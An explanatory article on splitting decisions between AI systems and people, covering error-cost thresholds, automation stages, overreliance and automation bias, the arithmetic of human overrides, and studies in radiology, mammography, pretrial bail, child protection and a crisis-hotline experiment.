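# Dividing prediction and decision between AI systems and people

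## What it means to split a decision between a person and an AI system

An AI system can help a person make a decision in two main ways. In a predict-and-override design, the system shows a prediction (an estimate of some unknown fact) or a recommendation (the answer or action the person should choose), and the person may accept or replace it. In an information-only design, the system supplies evidence, warnings or projections of what may happen, and the person draws the conclusion. Examples come from medicine, fact-checking, the courts, credit, aviation and chess. The choice of design affects how often the final decision is right, what kinds of mistakes people make, and who is accountable for them.

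A radiologist on a night shift, for example, might check an elderly patient's head CT (a stack of X-ray cross-sections) for bleeding inside the skull after a fall. Early treatment of such a bleed matters a great deal, but rising workloads and thin night staffing slow the reading of scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) explains that emergency departments have therefore taken an interest in software that also analyses the images.

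Handling this one scan involves five steps. The radiologist first gathers information: the images, an older scan, and a note that the patient takes blood thinners. The radiologist uses this information to predict how likely a bleed is, then weighs the two possible mistakes, which are calling out the neurosurgical team for nothing and leaving a bleed untreated. Next, the radiologist chooses what to do, and finally acts by picking up the phone or signing a normal report. All this may take a few minutes, and the radiologist may never put a number on any of it. Separating the steps is still useful because software can take over some but not others.

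### How the costs of error set a threshold

Suppose the radiologist has only two options, to alert the surgeons or not, and let p be the probability of a bleed. Alerting them when there is no bleed is a false alarm. Failing to alert them when there is one is a miss. If each mistake has a cost, measured against what the right choice would have brought, then alerting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and not alerting has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Alerting is the better choice when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which happens when p exceeds a threshold p*:

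p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold p* is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. The radiologist should then alert the surgeons whenever the probability of a bleed is above 5%, even though 19 out of 20 patients at exactly 5% have no bleed. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a brain injury. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) gives a less extreme example, a cancer for which a miss does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 0.2.

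Acting on a cut-off also implies a judgment about how bad one error is compared with the other, whether or not the person thought about it. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) point out in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that a doctor who treats at a 5% probability of disease has in effect judged an untreated disease to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

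Data about brains cannot determine how much worse a missed case is than an unneeded treatment. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold has to rest on medical grounds and that the weights may vary with the patient's condition and preferences, the health system and even the clinician. In their example, a model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A 40% threshold implies that a missed cancer is only one and a half times as bad as an unneeded advanced operation. Two surgeons at opposite ends of that range could accept the same estimate of 20% and plan different operations, each consistent with their own threshold.

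Developers can also set a threshold without meaning to. A common statistical method picks the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of real bleeds the software catches) and specificity (the share of bleed-free scans it correctly passes). As Van Calster and colleagues note, this treats the two as equally important and implies that the best threshold equals the prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025), 98 of 682 head scans of emergency patients (14.4%) showed a bleed. Developers who used this method on such patients would, without choosing to, set the software to weight a miss about six times as heavily as a false alarm.

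Suppose the software displays "bleed: 8%". A radiologist who considers a missed bleed 19 times as bad as a needless alert will alert the surgeons. If the patient has refused any operation, an alert can achieve less and a miss does less harm, so the same radiologist might put the ratio at 4 to 1 and not alert them. The radiologist can make either choice because the probability doesn't include a judgment about how bad each error is. If the software instead displays the recommendation "no alert needed", someone has already compared the 8% with a threshold that the radiologist cannot see. A radiologist who disagrees cannot tell whether the disagreement is about the likelihood of a bleed or about how bad each error would be.

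The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 8 in 100 scans with a reading of 8% show a bleed. It covers two options, and adding a third, such as repeating the scan in six hours, would require a second threshold. The p in the rule is the radiologist's final estimate, which may differ from the software's figure if the software has no access to the note about blood thinners. The threshold p* is the one a person should use, given the consequences of each kind of error. How much evidence people actually require before they say yes is a separate, empirical matter, and is called the criterion in signal detection theory.

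### The range of AI outputs

Software for the head CT could produce any of six kinds of output, ranging from the one that leaves the radiologist the most work to the one that leaves the least.

| Output | On the head CT | What remains for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records | Last year's scan and the medication list open beside the new images | All of the interpretation and everything after it |
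| Selected evidence | Four cross-sections out of thirty appear first, for a closer look | Judging whether they show blood, and checking the other 26 |
| Warning flag | The scan moves up the queue with the label "suspected bleed" | Reading the whole scan and reaching a conclusion |
| Probability | "Bleed: 8%" | Adding other knowledge, weighing costs, choosing, acting |
| Recommended action | "Alert neurosurgery" | Accepting or overriding, then acting |
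| Action taken unless stopped | The software pages the surgeons after two minutes unless the radiologist cancels | Noticing in time |

The first three belong to the information-only design and the last two to the predict-and-override design. The order does not reflect how sophisticated the software is. To pick four cross-sections out of thirty, a program must internally estimate where blood might be. That estimate may come from the same model that could have displayed a probability, but the radiologist never sees it as an answer.

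Flags are the most familiar of these outputs in radiology. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) describes tools that screen incoming scans for urgent findings and move suspicious ones up the radiologist's worklist. One such tool is Rapid ICH, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in its current form in 2022. According to clearance documents reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the software notifies radiologists of a suspected bleed and sends a small preview image that they may not use for diagnosis. It does not point to a location in the scan or remove any case from the queue. Radiologists remain responsible for viewing the full images. The ban on pointing comes from the US regulation for this class of device, published on FindLaw, which covers software that does not "mark, highlight, or direct users' attention" to a specific place in the image.

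Flagging still requires a threshold, because the software must either flag a scan or not. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Neuroimaging Pathways* (2025) lists a commercial head CT product with two preset operating points, one with a sensitivity of about 90% and the other with a specificity of about 90%. Choosing between them means choosing how many false flags to accept for each bleed caught. The flag remains information-only because the decision that depends on it is modest. If the radiologist reads every scan in full anyway, a false flag only changes the order of the queue. If a hospital began to skip the scans without flags, the same software with the same settings would be deciding which patients get a diagnosis.

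The probability is hard to classify. It is a prediction, so a system that displays one has a predict-and-override design by definition, but it names no action, and how much it settles depends on the question. If the radiologist only has to report whether there is a bleed, a probability of 97% effectively answers the question. If the question is whether this patient should have surgery tonight, the same 97% is one piece of evidence among several. A display that turns red above 5%, or a hospital protocol that requires a phone call above 5%, also turns the score into a recommendation, although the model has not changed. The law may even treat a credit score as the decision itself when a lender simply adopts it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes of a European case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

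### Stages of automation, and prediction versus judgement

The idea of dividing a task into parts and automating them separately comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a system might collect every measurement in an aircraft automatically but leave the pilot to decide what to do. Their scale for the decision stage has ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At higher levels, it narrows the options or suggests one. Higher still, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time (the last row of the table above), and at the highest level it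 acts without regard to the human. They thought the choice of stage and level was important because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

Four of the five pieces of work on the head CT fit this scheme without trouble, but the weighing of costs has no stage of its own. It disappears into the selection of a decision. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, pulled it out again. The three economists start from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty, in which a person picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

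expected payoff of an action = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × payoff of the action in that state)

Prediction improves the probabilities used in a decision, but not the payoffs, which the textbook treats as known. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption and use the word judgement for the work of finding out the payoffs, which takes time and effort. Their simplest example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card payment. If the bank knows for certain whether the payment is honest or fraudulent, the choice is easy. If it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to let a fraud through. In their radiology example, a machine gives a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Judgement here means working out what a biopsy would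 be worth in each of the three cases, and what doing nothing would be worth. The two costs in the formula for p* are differences between such payoffs.

In their model, prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, meaning that better prediction makes judgement more valuable. This seems right for the head CT, because a precise 8% is of little use to a hospital that has never worked out what it would do at 8%. The economists leave open whether the judgement is best made by the radiologist or further along the chain of care. For the head CT, the emergency doctor who has talked to the patient may well know more about how harmful a miss would be.

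The weak point is the assumption that only people can exercise judgement. Agrawal and colleagues defended it by arguing that an AI had no way to work out payoffs that reside with humans. But any system that makes a recommendation relies on some set of payoffs, whether a designer entered them or a model learned them from past human decisions. The distinction between prediction and judgement is easier to defend as one between two questions (what is true, and how bad each mistake would be) than as one between AI systems and people. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), by the same economists, makes a weaker claim, that whether tools that extend the mind complement human judgement depends on the type of tool.

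### Trust, reliance and their errors

Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the final decision follows the AI's output, while trust is an attitude, the extent to which the person believes the AI can be depended on. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. A radiologist who doubts the software may still follow it because the hospital requires a written reason for every override, meaning a final decision that departs from the AI's stated answer. Another radiologist may trust the software but read each scan so thoroughly that its output never changes a report.

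Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. For example, the software displays "no bleed" and the radiologist signs a normal report, although a thin film of blood lies along the inside of the skull. Underreliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, as when the software correctly reports a bleed and the radiologist dismisses the bright spot as a harmless calcium deposit. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation "disuse". Usage has remained loose. In *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026) mapped the terms in ten earlier reviews and found "overreliance" used for both a cause and its result. They too treat trust as a state and reliance as behaviour.

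Under the narrow definitions, overreliance and underreliance depend on the correct reading of the scan, which the radiologist does not know at the time. If the software is right on 95 of 100 scans that look ambiguous to the human eye, following it every time is sensible but still produces five cases of overreliance. The number of such cases therefore does not measure carelessness. A radiologist could also reduce it to zero by ignoring the software altogether, but this would produce cases of underreliance. Both terms also apply only when the software states an answer. Software that only selects four cross-sections gives the radiologist no answer to override, though it can still mislead if the blood is in one of the other 26.

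Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. It differs from overreliance in general because it requires that contrary information. A radiologist who accepts the software's "no bleed" when the blood is too faint for anyone to see has relied on a wrong answer without showing automation bias. The bias is the likely explanation if the blood is plainly visible and the radiologist would have reported it without the software. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the radiologist reports a bleed that the software wrongly indicated, despite what the images show. In an error of omission, the radiologist overlooks a visible bleed because the software raised no flag and the radiologist has come to expect one whenever there is a bleed.

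Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose 100 scans show bleeds, and the radiologist alone would catch 90 of them and the software alone 94. If the two together catch 97, with no more false alarms than before, they are complementary. If they catch 92, the software has helped the radiologist, but the hospital would have found more bleeds by using the software alone. *Real-Life Performance* describes complementarity between the software and junior radiologists in detecting bleeds after head injury. This is possible only if the two miss different bleeds and the radiologist can tell often enough which of them is right when they disagree.

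## When human override improves on the AI's prediction and when it makes it worse

A radiologist who can override the software's reading of a scan can correct its mistakes, but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. The final readings are more accurate than the software's own only if the radiologist corrects more errors than they introduce.

### How many errors a person has to catch

Let a be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its answer is right. Let r1 be the person's rate of being right in those cases, and r0 the person's rate of being right in the cases where the AI is wrong. Then

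team accuracy = a·r1 + (1 − a)·r0

The AI alone would score a. The team beats that score only if

(1 − a)·r0 > a·(1 − r1)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If a question has only two possible answers, every override does one or the other, so the person improves on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

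Suppose the software is right on 90% of 1,000 scans and the radiologist overrides 5% of its right answers. The radiologist then spoils 45 of the 900 right answers, and must correct more than 45 of the 100 errors to improve on the software alone. If the software is right on 98% of the scans, the same override rate spoils 49 right answers, and there are only 20 errors to correct. The team would do worse than the software alone even if the radiologist corrected every error. Overrides could improve accuracy only if the radiologist overrode fewer than about 2% of the right answers (20 out of 980).

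| AI accuracy | Share of AI errors to catch if the person keeps 95% of right answers | Share to catch if the person keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | more than 12% | more than 2% |
| 90% | more than 45% | more than 9% |
| 95% | more than 95% | more than 19% |
| 98% | impossible | more than 49% |
| 99% | impossible | more than 99% |

The required share grows with the ratio a/(1 − a), which is 9 at an accuracy of 90% and 49 at 98%. A person whose overrides used to help can therefore start doing harm after a software update makes the AI more accurate, even if their own skill hasn't changed. To keep adding value, they have to override less often and with better reasons.

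The formula weights all errors equally, which matters when one kind is much worse than the other. Suppose the software is right on 98% of 1,000 scans, and the radiologist's overrides catch 10 missed bleeds but add 49 false alarms. Accuracy falls from 98% to 94.1%. But if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, catching 10 bleeds does as much good as avoiding 190 false alarms, so the overrides were well worth making.

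### Combining a prediction with one's own view

A person who sees the AI's answer has to decide how far it should move their own estimate. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the AI's answer = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's answer is if there is a bleed than if there is none. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a bleed at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the software flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 10% of scans without one. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds to 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 1/9, which lowers the chance to 2.7%. A radiologist who alerts the surgeons when the chance is above 5% would have alerted them before seeing the software's output, but should defer to the software if it doesn't flag the scan,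 because the chance is then below 5%.

The ratio of 9 is correct only if the software's errors are unrelated to whatever made the radiologist suspicious. Suppose the radiologist noticed a faint bright patch, and the software reacts to such patches too. Among scans with such a patch, it might flag 95% of those with a bleed and 60% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, and a flag should raise the estimate only from 20% to 28%. A radiologist who raises it to 69% has counted the patch twice. If both judgments rest on the same evidence, read in the same way, their agreement adds no information. The radiologist can properly depart from the software's estimate because of information the software lacks, such as the note about blood thinners.

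Radiologists seem to double count evidence that they share with an AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues of radiologists' beliefs about abnormalities in X-rays. The model that best described the radiologists assumed that they ignored the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, which makes people change their beliefs too much. They also gave the AI's advice too little weight compared with their own first view, which makes people change their beliefs too little.

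Kovach and colleagues tested how people revise their beliefs when they do not know how an AI arrives at its answers. They showed 377 US residents up to 160 photographs of faces each. For every face, participants first estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An on-screen assistant then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after estimates.

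Under Bayes' theorem, people who are unsure should change their estimates a lot, and people who are nearly certain should change them little. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, its answer of "over 21" should raise an estimate of 50% to 80%, but an estimate of 5% to only 17%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the assistant contradicted a view they held with near certainty, and less when they were unsure. When it confirmed the view they already leaned towards, they often didn't change their estimates at all. On average, "over 21" had no effect once a participant's own estimate was above about 62%. The pattern was the same among participants who had been told the assistant's accuracy.

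People may treat such a message as a condition to satisfy. Someone who is 70% sure that the person is over 21 already agrees with "more likely over 21", so they see no reason to change their estimate. But ignoring agreement might also be justified, because the participant and the assistant looked at the same photograph and their evidence may overlap. Kovach and colleagues found that a Bayesian model that allows for overlap can fit almost any pattern short of complete certainty, so the experiment is better evidence of what people do than of how irrational their behavior is. The results still suggest that people gain little from an AI that agrees with them, even when its agreement is informative.

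### What radiologists did with wrong suggestions

The best-known measurement of r1 and r0 in medicine is in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published in May 2023. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating for breast images that guides the next step in care. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong.

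| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right (r1) | Right when it was wrong (r0) | Implied accuracy over the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the formula with a = 0.70, because 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct. By this estimate, only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. That group had five members and the other two had 11 each, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal.

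The low r0 figures drew most of the attention, but the r1 figures matter too. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups still gave a different rating in almost one in five cases. If the software had been right 95% of the time, readers who rejected that many correct suggestions could not have improved on its accuracy even by correcting every error.

Every reader saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones and did not measure how many of the 12 the readers would have rated correctly on their own. Some of the drop may therefore not be automation bias in the strict sense. Inexperienced readers followed suggestions that were too high more than the other two groups did, which is more direct evidence of bias. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also points out that an error rate of 12 in 40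 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real clinic.

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Seeing the AI's output reduced the readers' ability to catch its errors, so a hospital cannot work out r0 by testing its radiologists without the software.

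This test set, too, contained far more AI errors than a normal clinic would see, and AI support can do more good than harm when errors are rare. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Both rates may also change as people get used to a system. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

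### Relying at the right rate and in the right cases

Researchers often judge reliance by counting cases of overreliance and underreliance, but these counts can seem to contradict the overall result. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the person wrongly overrides 4.5 of those on average and corrects 3 of the AI's 10 errors. The team is right 88.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone, so the person should have deferred more. Yet 7 of the team's 11.5 errors are cases of overreliance, where the person followed the AI when it was wrong, which looks like a reason to defer less.

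Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose the occasions. They define the reliance level only over cases of disagreement:

reliance level = probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own

They then compare the person's score with two others. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own first answer. The benchmark is the score of an ideally rational decision maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks one of the two. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining them can add. Guo and colleagues divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts, each measured as a fraction of that gap:

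- reliance loss: benchmark minus the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level
- discrimination loss: that best score minus the person's actual score

Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question in 100 cases, the AI is right in 70 and the radiologist in 30, and careful study of the scans would always reveal which one is right. A radiologist who follows the AI in exactly 70 cases has the ideal reliance level. But if the radiologist picks those 70 at random, the expected number of right answers is only 58 (70% of 70, plus 30% of 30), compared with 70 from always following the AI. Because the reliance level is ideal, the whole shortfall from a possible 100 is discrimination loss.

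Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, which lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from hearing the human view, so training people in when to trust the AI could not have made those teams much better than the AI alone.

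A designer who makes people more or less trusting in general changes only their reliance level. To reduce discrimination loss, the designer must help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heat map of the words behind its prediction.

### Results across many experiments

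Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

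The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding the person made performance worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which tested different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. To reach 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

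Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but a similar split would arise without that skill, because the effect of overrides also depends on the AI's accuracy. A person who keeps 90% of the AI's right answers and corrects half of its errors raises accuracy from 70% to 78% with one AI, but lowers it from 90% to 86% with a better one. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article for general readers, suggests two psychological reasons for needless overrides: people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and they underestimate the AI even after seeing its accuracy.

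In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. The gap can be large. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning with 50 physicians, which Sánchez reports, physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the formula gives no reason to expect the gap to close as models improve.

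The two analyses differ on explanations. In the earlier one, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed the combined result. In the later one, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Teams in the later analysis also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. Only three of the 106 experiments in the earlier analysis divided the task this way in advance; in over 95% of its systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. These findings compare different experiments, so other differences between the experiments might explain them. The studies also vary so widely that neither average can be used to predict what will happen in a given hospital or court.

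### Judges who override risk scores

In many US courts, judges get a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Their overrides are hard to evaluate because of the selective labels problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases. Random assignment let the researchers calculate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the tool,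 though not either rate by itself. For the tool alone, which never decided a case, they could calculate only upper and lower limits.

In interim data on 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble, so the judge's overrides made the decisions less harsh. But seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, and there was no sign that it helped the judge choose which recommendations to override.

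Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favorable result for judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. This comparison separates disagreements about risk from disagreements about how to weigh the harms of release and detention, which a bare recommendation mixes together. A judge who overrides only because they weigh those harms differently will have the same rate of misconduct among released defendants as the algorithm. Any difference in that rate must come from the quality of the judge's predictions, with a higher rate meaning worse predictions. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the economists relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random and on some judges releasing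 more people than others.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the Dane County cases where the judge had not seen the tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Some of the tool's false positives may therefore reflect a stricter threshold rather than poorer prediction. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate constant. The Dane County trial also covered very few decision makers (Grimon and Mills, whose own trial appears below, count one judge), and an average over many judges may look quite different. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider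 evidence and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The successful judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, and they had similar years of experience. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Access to extra information is therefore not enough to make overrides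 worthwhile, since the weaker judges had it too and it made their decisions noisier. Angelova and colleagues regard this part of their evidence as suggestive.

### What child protection workers knew that the algorithm did not

One child welfare trial found that discretion worked well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The teams could see the scores for a random set of families but not for the others. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

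Among children whose teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams chose better among children with similar scores, without carrying out more investigations overall or investigating more of the high-scoring children. Children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than the corresponding children in the control group, and investigators more often found injuries on the children they did visit.

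The workers knew what the new report alleged, but the algorithm did not have the report's text, and its score rested mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. Training before the trial had prepared workers for cases where this difference matters. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, yet the law still required an investigation. A child with a long history might get a high score even though the new report described nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. The team heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score. When scores were available, the notes of the team's discussions more often mentioned other children in the household and, for families with a record, what was new and what was past. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could give more attention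 to the current report. Consistent with this, the benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

Whether the workers beat the algorithm is less certain. State law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done, using assumptions favourable to it. Teams with scores did better than the algorithm when the assumed effect of an investigation was realistic, but the difference was not statistically significant. Children with the top score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate provide stronger evidence. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score, but only 0.1 above average when it had one. Requiring teams with scores to investigate every top-scoring child would therefore have added little, because the children they passed over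 were mostly not in unusual danger. The algorithm alone would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without the score did. Grimon and Mills relate their results to earlier studies, including one by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in which experts with extra contextual information partly corrected an algorithm's biases.

The county's partners had kept the algorithm's inputs narrow, and Grimon and Mills suggest that this helped because workers knew exactly what the score left out. A language model could now read the allegation too, and a score that used it would probably be more accurate. But the workers would have less to add, and when they disagreed with the score, they would find it harder to tell whether they had seen something the model missed.

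## Why a recommendation changes decisions beyond the information it carries

Two people can see the same model output and decide differently because one reads it as an instruction and the other as a warning. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each emergency, the researchers randomly varied the man's race (white or African-American) and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

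One group decided without AI. Each of the other four saw output from either a biased or an unbiased language model, worded as either advice or a flag. Adam and colleagues made the biased model by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, on 2,000 short example sentences, after which it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants given advice read that "our model thinks you should call for police help", or the equivalent for medical help. Participants in the flag groups either read that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence or saw no flag. Since a risk of violence was the only permitted reason to call the police, a flag carried the same information as advice to call them.

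The table shows the odds of a police call for African-American men compared with white men, and for Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary did not mention. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Participants | Men in crisis | No AI | Biased model, advice | Biased model, flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American | 0.84 | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
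| Clinicians | Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts | African-American | 1.10 | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts | Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations. Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias, although the summaries stated race and religion openly. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or a voice might have brought out biases that a plain statement did not.

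The researchers also measured adherence, meaning how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that the participant did so. With the biased model, the odds ratio was 2.82 with advice and 0.87 with flags for clinicians, and 3.82 and 0.99 for non-experts. Biased flags therefore had no detectable effect on either group. These figures are stronger evidence for the effect of wording than the disparities in the table, because the intervals for adherence with advice and with flags do not overlap. The intervals around the clinicians' disparities for African-American men, 1.54 and 1.12, overlap so much that chance could explain the gap.

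Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Clinicians' adherence to it fell from 2.74 with advice to 1.57 with flags, and non-experts' adherence fell from 2.87 to 1.18, which was no longer statistically significant. A hospital that replaced advice with flags to protect its staff from a biased model would therefore lose some of the benefit of an unbiased one. Clinicians still responded to flags from the unbiased model but not to flags from the biased one. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. The experiment measured disparity and adherence, not accuracy, so it cannot show which wording would lead to better decisions.

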